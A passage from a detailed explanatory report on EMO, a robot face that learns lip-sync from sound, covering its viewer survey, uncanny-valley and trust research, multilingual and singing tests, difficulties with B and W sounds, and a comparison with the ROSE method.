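| 4 | Bilabials, /f/ and /v/, rounded vowels | 61% | Fricatives and open vowels |
| 5 | Bilabials, /f/ and /v/, rounded vowels | 66% | Closures and rounding |
| 12 | Bilabials, /f/ and /v/, rounded vowels | 66% | Closures and rounding |
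| 10 | Bilabials, /f/ and /v/, other fricatives | 60% | Fricatives and open vowels |
| 13 | Bilabials, /f/ and /v/, other fricatives | 72% | Closures and rounding |

The closures-and-rounding group also consists of the five clips in which EMO's method did best, and the other group consists of the five in which it did worst. Grouping the clips this way would produce a gap even if viewers liked the method equally in every clip. With 100 votes per clip, chance alone would typically make the method's share vary by 4.8 points around its average. The best five of 13 clips would then beat the worst five by about 9 points on average, compared with the actual gap of 10.2 points.

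The actual variation between all 13 clips is 5.2 points, which is also close to what chance would produce, so the survey offers little evidence that EMO's advantage depends on the sounds. The advantage was consistent, though, with EMO's method coming first in every clip.

### Is EMO close to crossing the uncanny valley?

"We are close to crossing the uncanny valley," Hu said in Columbia Engineering's announcement. In the paper, he and his colleagues more cautiously call their robots "still far from natural" but a step closer to crossing it. The survey can't show how close they are, because viewers can prefer one mouth to another and still find both creepy.

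Lipson told Science News Explores that the lips contribute most to the uncanny valley effect. Martina Mara, who studies how people feel about humanlike robots at Johannes Kepler University Linz, called the lip motion "very impressive" but said that people usually respond to the consistency of the whole face. The Science News Explores writer didn't find EMO creepy when it sang, although its head and eyes still moved a bit jerkily. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that a face can be imperfect without causing unease.

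Alexander Diel, a neuroscientist at LVR University Hospital Essen, told Science News Explores that unease is associated with prediction error, the brain's response to something that doesn't fit an expected pattern. Badly timed movement can break such a pattern. Diel, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions*, using Nikola, an android head with 35 air-driven actuators. They made the upper half of its face lag behind the lower half, and 64 people rated how uncanny the expressions looked.

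Nikola's smile looked more uncanny when the right side of its upper face lagged by a quarter of a second and the left side by half a second. Its angry expression looked more uncanny only when the delays were twice as long. This is direct evidence that bad timing can make an android more unsettling, but the faces weren't speaking, so the experiment tested parts of the face moving out of time with each other rather than lips moving out of time with a voice. The delays were also much longer than the one-frame shift in the EMO study.

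Other results from the same researchers are less clear. In *Differences in configural processing for human versus android dynamic facial expressions* (2023), delays made the emotions on human faces look weaker to 75 people but made no difference for the android's face. In *The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents* (2023), ratings of human, android and computer-generated faces followed an "uncanny slope" instead of a valley. If that is the usual pattern, making a face more humanlike may change how uneasy people feel, but without the dip and recovery that a valley implies.

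Mara's point about consistency has some experimental support. In *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017), people rated figures as eerier and cut short more encounters with them when the figures had unusual features or were hard to classify as human or robot. Robots with a very humanlike head on a mechanical body caused some of the strongest aversion. Better lip movements wouldn't remove that mismatch, and might make it more obvious.

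Diel suggested avoiding the problem by showing simple expressions, such as smileys, on a screen. A small University of Glasgow experiment fits this advice. According to Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), 24 volunteers used augmented-reality headsets to see different faces on a cushion-like robot with a tail. They ranked anime-style faces as highly as animal-like ones. The robot was a pet, not a conversation partner, so the result doesn't show that people would rather talk to a cartoon than to EMO.

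### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

A robot's expressive behavior may change how people react to its mistakes, even if they like the behavior. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied this with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction*. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper spoke the same lines to all of them, but it made eye contact, gestured and nodded with only half of them and stayed still with the rest.

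Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes sessions in which each man chatted with Pepper, chose the most useful of three items for a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper then argued for a different item and criticized the ranking, and the researchers recorded how often the man changed his mind. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic.

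After Pepper began making errors, its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half. Their trust dropped sharply whether or not the robot was expressive. But only the expressive robot's errors raised activity in brain regions that people use to notice broken social rules and work out what others intend.

With the expressive robot, closer coordination between these regions also predicted higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. Higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. Topoglu and colleagues interpret the oxytocin here as a sign of vigilance. The analyses were exploratory, so these links need confirmation, but oxytocin doesn't always rise when people warm to a robot. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* (2020) found that oxytocin fell in people who touched a comforting robot,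 and that those with lower levels were more willing to meet the robot again.

Accounts of the Pepper study differ on whether expressiveness increased the loss of trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says trust declined faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), all four of whom worked on the study, say in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors damaged trust in both versions, and that expressiveness changed how the brain handled them. Despite the headline, their description fits the reported results better. The men in the study lost trust in both robots, but with the expressive one the loss was more closely connected to their brain activity, hormones and decisions.

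A friendly conversation can also make a robot's later errors more damaging to trust. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which people had a get-to-know-you chat with a robot before it made mistakes in a task. They trusted it less than people who hadn't had the chat.

These findings apply to EMO only indirectly. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* explains that Pepper can't make facial expressions because its face is rigid. Pepper's errors were in what it said and when, not in its lip movements. The participants were all men, and Ayaz and colleagues describe them as young.

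Still, Hu expects that combining EMO's lips with a chatbot such as ChatGPT will deepen people's connection with the robot. If realistic lips have the same effect as Pepper's nods and gestures, people may react to the chatbot's blunders as they would to a rude or careless person, but nobody has tested this with EMO.

### Trust that a robot has not earned

It is reasonable to lose trust in a robot that talks nonsense, but Hu and colleagues warn that people may also trust a robot because of its face. They say someone could exploit a robot's emotional connection with unsuspecting users, especially children and older people. They also list people with cognitive decline among those most at risk of trusting a robot too much. They add that even a well-meant robot could create attachments that harm normal relationships.

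The paper nevertheless proposes using such robots for education, cognitive stimulation and elder care, so the people who might benefit most are also those the researchers consider most vulnerable. Lipson said in the university's announcement that "we have to go slowly and carefully", but neither he nor the paper specifies limits on who should use the robot or for what. Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers behind the Pepper study, gave a more useful standard when he told George Mason University that trust "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized". By that standard, a better face would be a problem if it made people trust a robot's advice more even though the advice was no better.

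Mara thinks people without technical skills may find humanlike robots more intuitive to use. But she also told Science News Explores that people might become attached to such a machine and start to care about its "well being". Lipson distinguished this from affection for a puppy or a teddy bear, which nobody mistakes for a human. He worries that people who mistake a machine for a person may choose it over human company.

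For now, EMO's silicone skin has a slight blue tint so that people can't mistake the robot for a person. The tint doesn't address the risk that people will become attached to the robot. As Lipson's example shows, people can love a teddy bear while knowing what it is, and the men in the Pepper study reacted socially to an obvious robot. Somebody who wanted EMO to pass for human could also easily swap the magnetic skin for one in a natural color.

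## How well does it manage other languages, accents and singing?

EMO copied its target videos about as closely in ten other languages as it did in English. But nobody checked whether those videos showed the right mouth shapes, and no native speakers rated the results. The evidence on accents comes from two English voices, and the evidence on singing is a film of one song.

### The eleven-language test

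Hu and colleagues tested EMO in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic, with one sentence per language. For English they used two voices, a female one (English1) and an older man's (English2). They scored each recording by latent error, the mismatch between EMO's real face and the computer-generated target video.

The mean errors for the other ten languages all fell within English1's error bars. Errors for Russian and Chinese varied slightly more, which Hu and colleagues attribute to those languages' complex sounds. They conclude that training mostly on one language can be enough for a robot that has to speak many, which would greatly reduce the data it needs.

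Falling within the error bars is an easy standard to meet. The bars show the standard deviation, which measures how much the error varies from frame to frame, not how precisely the average is known. In the three English passages of the main test, the standard deviation was 46 to 65% of the mean. If English1 varied as much, another language could have a mean error about 50% higher and still fall within its range. The test would still have exposed a serious failure, because even a one-frame shift in the main test raised the error far beyond this range.

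Because each language was tested with one sentence, we also can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the sentence or the speaker. A Russian sentence full of /p/ and /b/ may be harder for the motors than one with few lip closures, and a fast speaker is harder to follow than a slow one. Hu and colleagues call the variation in Russian and Chinese acceptable but don't say how much would be too much.

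### What "unseen during training" means

The paper's abstract says ten of the languages were "unseen during training". How much that means depends on the network:

| Network | What it learned from | Languages in that material |
|---|---|---|
| FAT, which controls the motors | EMO's own images and motor commands | None, because the training used no sound |
| VAE, which compresses the images | Real and synthesized pictures of EMO | None directly, but the synthesized pictures show EMO speaking, probably in English |
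| Wav2Lip, which draws the target videos | BBC television, if the team used the released version | English |

English sound is therefore as new to the FAT as Arabic sound. The FAT may still have trained more on English mouth shapes, because the team used synthesized speech to choose which of EMO's movements to keep.

Calling a language "unseen" is a stronger claim for Wav2Lip, because this network has to produce a mouth shape from a sound. The claim is probably true of the released version, but Hu and colleagues don't discuss which languages Wav2Lip was trained on.

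### Why the method can cross languages

EMO's software converts sound into pictures, then pictures into motor commands, without identifying any words, so it doesn't need a transcript or a pronouncing dictionary. By contrast, a system that plays stored visemes needs new pronunciation rules for every language.

Prajwal and colleagues designed Wav2Lip to work with any speech, and different languages share many lip movements. The lips close for the /m/ in the Korean "eomma" much as they do in the English "mama". Many differences between languages are also hard to see. Chinese speakers produce tones by changing the pitch of the voice, and Arabic speakers make several consonants deep in the throat, so a robot can ignore both and still look fairly convincing.

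EMO's range of mouth shapes is also unlikely to be the main obstacle. Its mouth was built for the 40 or so sounds of English, and Hu and colleagues put the average for all languages at around 30. A language with fewer sounds can still have some that English lacks, but EMO may already be able to make the lip shapes they need. The software then has to choose the right shape for each unfamiliar sound.

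### Wrong shapes that would score well

For the vowel in French "tu", a speaker holds the tongue roughly as for "ee" but rounds the lips as for "oo". This lip-rounding is the main difference between "vie" (life) and "vue" (view). German has a similar vowel in "Tür" (door), and Mandarin has one in the syllable "yu", which also differs from "yi" mainly in lip-rounding.

If Wav2Lip treated the vowel in "vue" as an English "ee", it would draw spread lips. EMO could get a low latent error by copying them closely, but a French viewer would see the robot mouthing "vie".

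Wav2Lip might get this vowel right, because rounding the lips audibly changes the sound. Many people in southern England also now pronounce the vowel in "goose" with the tongue well forward, closer to the French one, and Wav2Lip may have learned from such speakers on British television.

The first consonant in "Fuji" may be harder. Japanese speakers make it by blowing air between both lips, whereas English speakers make /f/ by putting the lower lip against the upper teeth. The two consonants sound alike, so a network trained on English could easily produce the English lip shape.

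The eleven-language test is good evidence that EMO's motors can follow new sequences of mouth shapes, but weak evidence that its lips look right in Arabic. The test measures how closely EMO copies target videos made by Wav2Lip. If Wav2Lip drew only English mouth shapes, whatever the language, an Arabic video would be a new arrangement of familiar shapes, and EMO should copy it about as well as an English one. The error could be just as low if Wav2Lip drew perfect Arabic shapes within the robot's range, so the test can't distinguish between the two cases.

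People who speak the languages could have judged this, but the 1,300 people in the viewer survey saw only English clips.

### How other lip-sync software copes with new languages

In *Seeing the Sound*, Rafiei Oskooei, Aktaş and Keleş (2024) used Wav2Lip itself to make the former British prime minister Theresa May appear to speak Turkish, Persian and Arabic, one of which was in EMO's test. Native speakers rated three-minute video samples for how well the lips fitted the words and how natural they looked.

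The Persian speakers found the match excellent for most of the video, even for sounds that English doesn't have. The Turkish and Arabic speakers found the lips mostly accurate, with some errors. The Persian audio came from a professional studio and the rest from media videos on YouTube, so recording quality may explain part of the difference. These results are encouraging for EMO, although the physical robot could still fail to reproduce details that Wav2Lip draws correctly.

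Viewers generally rated Wav2Lip lower for naturalness. They noticed that the lips overreacted to slight sounds, which made some movements abrupt. That could be a bigger problem for EMO, whose motors have to follow each small movement.

A larger and less encouraging study, *A Bridge from Audio to Video* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2025), reports that talking-face software trained mainly on English often draws the wrong mouth shapes in other languages. The researchers asked 300 people, 20 for each of 15 languages, to rank videos from eight systems. One system, SadTalker, scored 4.45 for lip-sync in German but only 1.00 in French. These scores come from rankings, so they show how SadTalker compared with the other systems in each language, not how good its lip-sync looked. Still, they are a reason not to assume that success in one foreign language carries over to another.

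Su and colleagues also compared generated mouths with film of real people speaking each language, which can reveal wrong mouth shapes that EMO's test can't. On a scale where 1 means that the two mouths open, close and widen together perfectly, a system called Hallo2 scored 0.693, and 0.705 after further training on videos in 12 languages. Another system, MEMO, improved its score from 0.677 to 0.698.

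These gains are small, so English training data may be less of a handicap than Su and colleagues suggest, or these systems may be poorly designed to benefit from more languages. The researchers' own system, which links groups of similar sounds to groups of similar mouth shapes, scored 0.756. It ranked almost as highly in Korean, Burmese and Hindi as in the 12 languages in its multilingual training data, which did not include those three. That supports the idea that lip-sync can work in languages a system wasn't trained on, but this system had 12 to learn from. Wav2Lip was not one of the eight systems.

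Researchers disagree about whether the software needs the language to be specified. *Polyglot* (2026), a study of animated faces in 20 languages, concludes that it does, but Su and colleagues' system works without this information. Hu and colleagues describe no language setting in EMO's software, so if *Polyglot* is right, adding one could improve the target videos.

### Two voices are not a test of accents

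Hu and colleagues found no notable drop in performance with the older man's voice. They say this shows the system's potential for people with varied "speech patterns, accents, and tones". But they didn't test a range of accents, and they don't describe either speaker's accent, so the woman and the older man may have had the same one.

A deeper voice changes the sound without necessarily changing how the mouth moves, while a different accent can change both. For example, most people in England round their lips slightly for the vowel in "hot", and most Americans don't.

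EMO's method should have an advantage with accents because it works from the sound. A system that looked up "hot" in a British pronouncing dictionary would round the lips even if the voice was American. Wav2Lip could in principle draw the right shape for each speaker, though its accuracy probably depends on how similar the accent is to those in its training footage.

It is also unclear how much the comparison of the two voices shows about EMO itself, because the voice can affect the FAT only by changing the target video. Hu and colleagues don't say whether both voices read the same sentence. If they did, the two target videos may have been very similar.

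### The song and the album

In the film of EMO singing, the robot mouths an English song that Hu and colleagues generated with Suno, an AI music service. The song is about a "metalman" who longs to feel emotions. The Creative Machines Lab presents it as one of a dozen songs on EMO's debut album, *hello world_*, which is about life as a new robot, including learning to work with people and to smile.

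EMO lip-syncs to a song that Suno generated. The networks in the paper only move the robot's face and cannot write music or produce a voice, so the lab's web page gives EMO too much credit when it introduces the song with the words "A robot Composes a song and sings it".

Columbia Engineering says the researchers tested the robot with "some songs", but the paper's supplement contains a film of only one. Hu and colleagues did not report a latent error for it, and no viewers rated it, so their claim that the system can generalize to songs rests on the film. It shows that EMO can mouth a whole song, but the team chose that song, and how well the method would work on randomly chosen songs is unknown.

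### Why singing is different from speech

Singers stretch vowels to fit a melody but keep most consonants short. In the recordings that Fu and colleagues later used to test EMO's method on their own robot, the same sentence took 3.8 seconds to speak and 4.4 to sing. A slow ballad can stretch words much further. At 30 frames a second, a vowel spoken for a tenth of a second lasts three frames, and a note held for two seconds lasts 60.

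Long sung vowels give the motors more time to reach each position, but the lips then have to stay there. Many singers use vibrato, a regular wavering in pitch about five or six times a second. If Wav2Lip reacts to vibrato as it does to other slight changes in sound, EMO's lips could tremble on a note that a person would sing with a steady mouth.

Singers often open the jaw wider as the pitch rises, so an "ee" on a high note may look more like an "ah". Wav2Lip was trained on spoken sentences, so it may draw the narrower mouth shape of ordinary speech.

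Singers also time their sounds differently, often placing a consonant just before the beat so that the vowel starts on it. In a song with a strong rhythm, viewers may more easily notice when the lips close late. Instruments could cause further errors if Wav2Lip treated a drumbeat as part of the voice, and Hu and colleagues don't say whether they removed the accompaniment before generating the target video.

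*SingingBot* provides some evidence that software made for speech works poorly for songs. Its robot normally copies a generated video of a person singing. When the researchers instead took the robot's facial movements from software designed for emotional speech, an automatic score for how well the lips matched the sound fell from 2.31 to 1.02. The two sources also differ in other ways, so the speech software's lack of training on singing may not explain the whole drop.

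In the same study, forty people rated the robot's singing with its normal method, giving it an average of 3.57 out of 5 for lip-sync, 3.05 for emotion and 3.02 for realism. The lower marks for emotion and realism suggest that a singing robot needs more than well-timed lips. Wav2Lip changes only the mouth, so it can't add the raised eyebrows or widened eyes of an expressive singer. Hu and colleagues don't explain what controlled the rest of EMO's face during the song.

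## What does the robot still get wrong?

EMO has the most trouble with sounds like B, which requires closing the lips, and W, which requires puckering them. Lipson named both in Columbia Engineering's announcement as examples of lip motion that is still "far from perfect". The paper also calls the system "far from perfect" but doesn't name the sounds. EMO may also start some lip movements too late, and its head and eyes move less smoothly than its mouth.

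### Why B and W are difficult

For a /b/, the lips have to meet along their whole width, stay together briefly and part on time. When Schwartz and Savariaux filmed a French speaker saying strings of syllables such as "apa" and "aba", the speaker's lips began to close, on average, 20 to 40 milliseconds before the voice weakened. The lips also open with the burst of sound, so a robot can be late in closing its lips or in opening them. According to Prajwal and colleagues, viewers can recognize bad lip-sync lasting as little as 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, about as long as one /b/.

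EMO's motors have very little time to form the consonant that opens a syllable. In Chinese, according to Li and colleagues, that consonant takes up less than a fifth of the syllable. At five syllables a second, it would last under 40 milliseconds, which is little more than one of EMO's frames.

For a /w/, the corners of the mouth come forward and the lips push outward around a small opening. The vowel in "blue" needs a similar shape, but it lasts much longer, so the robot has time to form it. In "between", the /w/ is brief and the "ee" after it needs the corners drawn back, so they have to cross much of their range in one quick movement while the silicone resists.

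This is a likely explanation, but Lipson didn't say whether the motors, the skin or the target videos cause the trouble.

### How the paper can still report accurate closures

Hu and colleagues write that EMO "accurately forms" closed lips for the /m/ in "grandma" and the /b/ in "blue". They also report no visible lag when it goes from closed to open lips in "between" and "bat". Their account and Lipson's can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other.

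The paper's evidence is a set of still pictures, which can't show timing, and a film of single words, which people tend to say more slowly on their own than in a sentence. "Blue" is especially easy if EMO's lips are closed at rest, because they are already in position for /b/. "Grandma" is a better test because the lips have to close in the middle of the word.

Lipson said "we had" difficulties, so he may also have been describing an earlier stage. The closure loss, the training penalty for lips that don't close far enough, may have solved part of the problem. But he added that these abilities "will likely improve with time and practice", so he evidently thought they could still get better.

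EMO probably closes its lips well in slow, separate words and less reliably in continuous speech. Nobody has published a count of its successes and failures in either.

### Twenty-six words without a score

The words come from six groups that Hu and colleagues chose to cover different difficulties. They refer to 12 representative words but list 26:

| Words | Intended difficulty |
|---|---|
| mama, papa, grandma, grandpa, brother, sister | Closing the lips, often more than once in a word |
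| but, between, beyond, blue | Opening from a /b/ into short and long vowels |
| mat, hat, at, cat | Timing a final /t/ |
| father, spa, car, far | Holding a long vowel without trembling |
| boy, bat, map, pat | Changing quickly between closed and open lips |
| choose, jeep, chop, jump | Showing the upper and lower teeth |

Hu and colleagues filmed the robot mouthing the words and described the results as smooth and precise. They didn't report the latent error for these videos or ask viewers to rate them. The word list contains 22 bilabials, so they could have counted how many times the lips closed fully. It contains only one /w/, in "between", so it provides almost no evidence about the other sound Lipson mentioned.

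Some of the descriptions are also phonetically wrong. Hu and colleagues treat the final /t/ in "cat" as a sound that closes the lips, although the tongue makes it. *Research on the dynamic viseme of the lip shape* tracked a speaker's face with motion capture during a /t/. While the tip of the tongue blocked the air at the upper gums, the outer width of the lips hardly changed, from 5.85 to 5.87 centimetres. Hu and colleagues' table of survey clips lists "alveolar plosives", the group that includes /t/, separately from bilabials, the sounds made with both lips.

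They also say that "spa" requires the robot to hold its lips in a rounded position. In standard American and British English, the lips close for the /p/ and then open wide for an unrounded "ah". If EMO rounded its lips throughout the vowel, it would seem to be saying something closer to "spaw".

These mistakes in the descriptions matter because the word tests have no other standard. A viewer who relied on the descriptions would mark EMO down for keeping its lips apart at the end of "cat", even though that is the correct position. The mistakes don't affect EMO's movements, because nobody programmed the descriptions into it.

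### Preparing for a sound before it starts

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that EMO's lips and voice are still somewhat out of sync. They note that people typically begin to shape their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound starts. At 30 frames a second, that is two to nine frames, but the FAT, which controls EMO's lips, looks only one frame ahead.

One of their sources, *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech* (Chandrasekaran, Trubanova and colleagues, 2009), used X-ray recordings of markers on speakers' lips, sampled 146 times a second. It found that in words such as "problem" and "but", the lips closed 100 to 300 milliseconds before the sound started.

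Schwartz and Savariaux object that this lead is typical only after a pause, when people can see the lips move before they hear any sound, just as they can see a hammer coming down before they hear it hit the table. In their recordings of separate syllables, the lips led by 200 to 400 milliseconds. In the middle of "apa", however, the closing lips immediately change the sound of the first vowel, so the movement can be heard as well as seen. In such sequences, the timing ranged from the lips leading by 70 milliseconds to the sound leading by 20 milliseconds.

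The lips can still need to start moving early for a rounded vowel in the middle of speech. In "three stools", a speaker can start rounding the lips for the "oo" during the /s/ and /t/, because rounding has little effect on those consonants. Schwartz and Savariaux put this lead at 100 to 300 milliseconds.

EMO therefore needs to prepare furthest ahead for the first sound after a pause and for a rounded sound that follows consonants such as /s/ and /t/. The /w/ in "between" is a rounded sound that follows /t/, so late preparation may be part of the trouble with W.

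### How much preparation the target video can supply

Wav2Lip receives sound from slightly ahead of each frame. In a copy of its public script on Hugging Face, the sound for each frame starts at that frame's moment and lasts 16 steps at 80 steps a second, or 0.2 seconds. Any longer preparation has to come from the target video.

If Hu and colleagues used this script unchanged, Wav2Lip could start rounding EMO's lips up to six frames before an "oo". That covers much of the human range, though people sometimes start earlier. The FAT's short window would therefore be less of a handicap.

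The robot may get the first sound of a recording wrong. If the audio file begins exactly with the /b/ of "blue", the video has no earlier frames in which to close the lips. Adding a third of a second of silence to the start of the file would solve this, but Hu and colleagues don't say whether their files had any.

EMO may also stop moving its mouth too early at the end of speech. People often keep moving their mouths for a moment after the sound stops. Li and colleagues found that their own method cut this movement short after the final "gua" of a test sentence, because it depended on the energy of the sound. Once EMO's voice stops, Wav2Lip receives only silence, so it has no information about the last sound.

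A fifth of a second may also be too little sound for choosing the right mouth shape. *Interpretable Convolutional SyncNet* (2024) argues that a single picture can show a mouth shape, while a speech sound unfolds over time. Its network, which judges lip-sync, therefore uses 0.4 seconds of sound for five frames instead of the usual 0.2. *Exploring Phonetic Context-Aware Lip-Sync For Talking Face Generation* (2023) found that its face-drawing network produced the best lip shapes with about 1.2 seconds of sound. When 0.14 seconds of sound was missing, that network could still draw suitable lips by using the sounds around the gap.

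Wav2Lip also generates each frame independently, so it doesn't plan a movement from one frame to the next. Even with a perfectly timed video, a slow motor would move the lips late. Playing the voice slightly later would correct a constant lag in EMO's lips, but it wouldn't help when they have too little time to move between two shapes.

### What the proposed remedies would fix

Hu and colleagues suggest several improvements without saying which errors each should correct. More degrees of freedom would help with shapes the mouth can't form, so they might improve W if the current pout is too weak. They would help less with B, since EMO can already close its lips, unless the added motors were faster or sealed the lips better.

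More recordings of EMO would help if the current ones contain too few quick lip closures or strong pouts, but they wouldn't correct mistakes in the target videos.

The researchers also propose more "context depth", which would address late preparation. If the FAT received nine future frames instead of one, its input would grow from 52 numbers to 180 and cover the full 300 milliseconds, so it could start a slow movement sooner. The extra frames would add little delay when EMO reads out a text, because the audio is complete before the robot starts. With a live voice, the robot would have to wait about another quarter of a second.

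The FAT trains without sound, so a longer window would teach it more about how EMO's face moves, but not how people prepare to speak. Wav2Lip or its replacement would need more audio to capture that preparation.

A training loss that better matches what people notice could target small but obvious faults. The closure loss already does this for gaps between the lips, and a similar penalty for mouth corners that don't come far enough forward might help with the W sound. *On the Role of Lip Articulation in Visual Speech Perception* reports that viewers prefer exaggerated lip movements to dampened ones, and such a penalty would also suit that preference.

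The VAE, which compresses EMO's pictures, could also use a better loss. Its current loss counts errors over the whole image, so a gap between the lips has little effect because it covers so few pixels. Fu and colleagues trained their own VAE with an extra penalty for errors around the mouth and eyes. Without that penalty, the visual error around the mouth in their generated videos rose from 0.21 to 0.25. This supports the idea, although they tested it on videos of people, not a robot.

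The most ambitious proposal is a new module trained on sound, video and motor commands recorded together, which Hu and colleagues expect to reduce the remaining asynchrony. If the module also received the sound while EMO was speaking, it could prepare for a /b/ even when the target video showed a gap. Good training examples would be hard to get because recordings of EMO's current speech would include its current mistakes. The team would have to select the best performances or correct the commands.

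Li and colleagues tried a simpler remedy that isn't on the list, which is to hold the consonant's lip shape for longer than the sound lasts. In their formula, the vowel's share of the lip shape is

*w* = [(1 − cos π*τ*) / 2]^*a*

where *τ* runs from 0 at the start of the syllable to 1 at the end. They set *a* to 0.7 and say this prolongs the consonant. As printed, the formula does the opposite. A quarter of the way through the syllable, the vowel's share is 26%, compared with 15% when *a* is 1. Setting *a* to 2 would reduce it to 2% and give the lips more time to close. The idea could suit EMO, as long as the lips still opened with the burst of sound.

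### Why good lips are not enough

None of these remedies would steady the robot's head and eye movements, which a Science News Explores writer found "still a bit jerky". Hu and colleagues didn't measure those movements.

Lipson told The Debrief that lip motion is "half of the problem". In quiet places, people look at a speaker's eyes more than the mouth, so jerky eye movements may be at least as noticeable as a badly formed lip shape for W.

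A better lip-sync network wouldn't necessarily fix this. *Talk, Render, Act* (2026) notes, in discussing earlier animation software, that blinks and eyebrow movements are only weakly related to the sound of speech. The sound of "blue" determines when the lips should close, but not when the speaker should blink or look away. Those movements depend more on what the speaker means, whom they are looking at and what the listener is doing.

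When Fu and colleagues ran EMO's method on their own robot, people rated it 3.40 out of 5 for lip-sync but only 2.98 for realism and 2.73 for emotional resonance. This fits the view that viewers want more than accurate lips. However, Fu and colleagues' own method, which moves the whole face, had a similar gap, scoring 3.78 for lip-sync and 3.41 for realism. Adding eye and eyebrow movements may therefore not be enough. The movements also have to suit the words and one another, or the mouth will still look disconnected from the rest of the face, even if it moves smoothly.

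## How does EMO compare with other talking robot faces?

EMO's method for controlling its lips also works on another laboratory's robot. On that robot, it did far better than the simple baselines, but a newer method called ROSE did better still. Other recent talking faces were tested too differently for their scores to be ranked against EMO's. Columbia's claim that EMO was the first robot to learn lip motion for speech is too broad, because a robot face in Beijing had already done so in 2024.

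### A retest on another robot

After the Columbia paper came out, Fu and colleagues, who took no part in that study, tested EMO's lip-control network on their own robot head, which has 34 actuators for the face and neck. They retrained the network, which they call RIT, on 129,431 pictures of this head, then compared it with ROSE and three of the Columbia team's baselines.

Each method had to match recordings of an actor saying "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", and singing the sentence about the kids. Fu and colleagues measured latent error, the mismatch between the real face and a computer-generated reference:

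| Mean latent error | "Kids", spoken | "Dogs", spoken | "Kids", sung |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | 0.0158 | 0.0147 | 0.0171 |
| EMO's method (RIT) | 0.0202 | 0.0169 | 0.0195 |
| Landmark baseline | 0.4520 | 0.4034 | 0.4318 |
| Random selection | 0.5985 | 0.5969 | 0.6180 |
| Amplitude baseline | 0.6855 | 0.8295 | 0.9016 |

The landmark baseline's error is 22 to 24 times RIT's, so a large advantage over the baselines is not unique to EMO. ROSE's error is 12 to 22% lower than RIT's. RIT copied the sung clip about as closely as the spoken ones, a measurement the Columbia paper lacks, but the clip is too short to test long notes properly.

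People then rated clips of the robot on five-point scales:

| Method | Lip-sync | Realism | Emotional resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.36 |
| EMO's method (RIT) | 3.40 | 2.98 | 2.73 |
| Landmark baseline | 2.05 | 1.72 | 1.66 |
| Amplitude baseline | 1.69 | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| Random selection | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.41 |

Columbia's viewers only chose their favorite of three videos, so their survey didn't measure how realistic the movements looked. In these ratings, RIT's movements scored near the middle of the scale for realism. The landmark baseline also beat the amplitude baseline, whereas Columbia's viewers preferred the amplitude baseline. This is possibly because the landmark baseline had many more stored pictures to choose from this time, so it may have jumped less between frames.

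### Why ROSE's lead is less certain

There is strong evidence that EMO's method beats the baselines, but weaker evidence that ROSE beats EMO's method. The three clips last 12 seconds in total. In the "Dogs" clip, the two methods' errors differ by 0.0022, while each method's error typically varies by 0.007 to 0.009 from frame to frame. ROSE came first in all three clips and in all three ratings, but Fu and colleagues don't say how many people gave the ratings or how much they disagreed.

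The choice of sentences may also have helped ROSE. Both sentences come from RAVDESS, a public collection in which 24 actors speak and sing only these two. Fu and colleagues kept the test actor out of the training data but trained ROSE partly on other RAVDESS recordings, so ROSE had probably learned from other people saying the same words.

Both sentences contain only one /b/, in "by", and no /w/, so the test shows little about whether ROSE has solved the problems with B and W that Lipson described.

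Fu and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, and researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than someone else's. They don't say which encoder they used to calculate the latent errors. If it was ROSE's own, the score may have favored a controller trained on the same kind of latent values. A test by a third laboratory, with new sentences, would be more convincing.

### From sound to movement without a video

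EMO's software turns sound into a video of the robot's face, then turns the video into motor commands. ROSE skips the video and uses three networks to turn sound into a description of the movement, then turn that description into motor commands.

The first network learned to describe facial movement separately from a person's appearance. It represents a picture of a face as

picture = identity + *U* × movement

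where *U* is a set of basic directions of movement that all faces share. A person's smile and a robot's smile should therefore have similar movement numbers, even though the faces look different. Fu and colleagues trained this network on 32,021 clips of people, digital characters and their robot.

The second network generates the movement numbers from sound, text or both. It starts with random numbers, *x*₀, and gradually changes them into a movement, *x*₁. During training, the researchers mix the two:

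*x*(*τ*) = (1 − *τ*) *x*₀ + *τx*₁

Here *τ* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement). The network learns to predict the change needed, *x*₁ − *x*₀. If a random number is 0.2 and the right value is 1.0, the change is 0.8, and four steps of 0.2 would complete it. When the robot speaks, the right value is unknown, so the network has to predict the change from the sound.

The third network converts the movement numbers into actuator positions within the motors' limits. Like EMO's controller, it learned from random movements in front of a camera.

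Skipping the video prevents mistakes caused by images that blur a narrow gap between the lips, but the second network can still generate an open mouth for a /b/.

Fu and colleagues report that the direct route raised their robot's frame rate from 15 to 60 frames a second. At 15 frames a second, the motors receive a new command every 67 milliseconds, so a lip closure lasting 50 milliseconds could fall between two commands. At 60, they receive one every 17 milliseconds. The 15-frame figure describes a slower route that generates images and finds landmarks in them. It isn't a measurement of EMO, whose controller doesn't use landmarks. A higher frame rate also doesn't make a slow motor faster or necessarily shorten the delay between the voice and the lips.

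ROSE can also follow written descriptions of an expression, such as a smile or raised eyebrows, and it moves the whole face. This may be why its biggest lead over RIT was in emotional resonance.

### A library of Mandarin mouth movements

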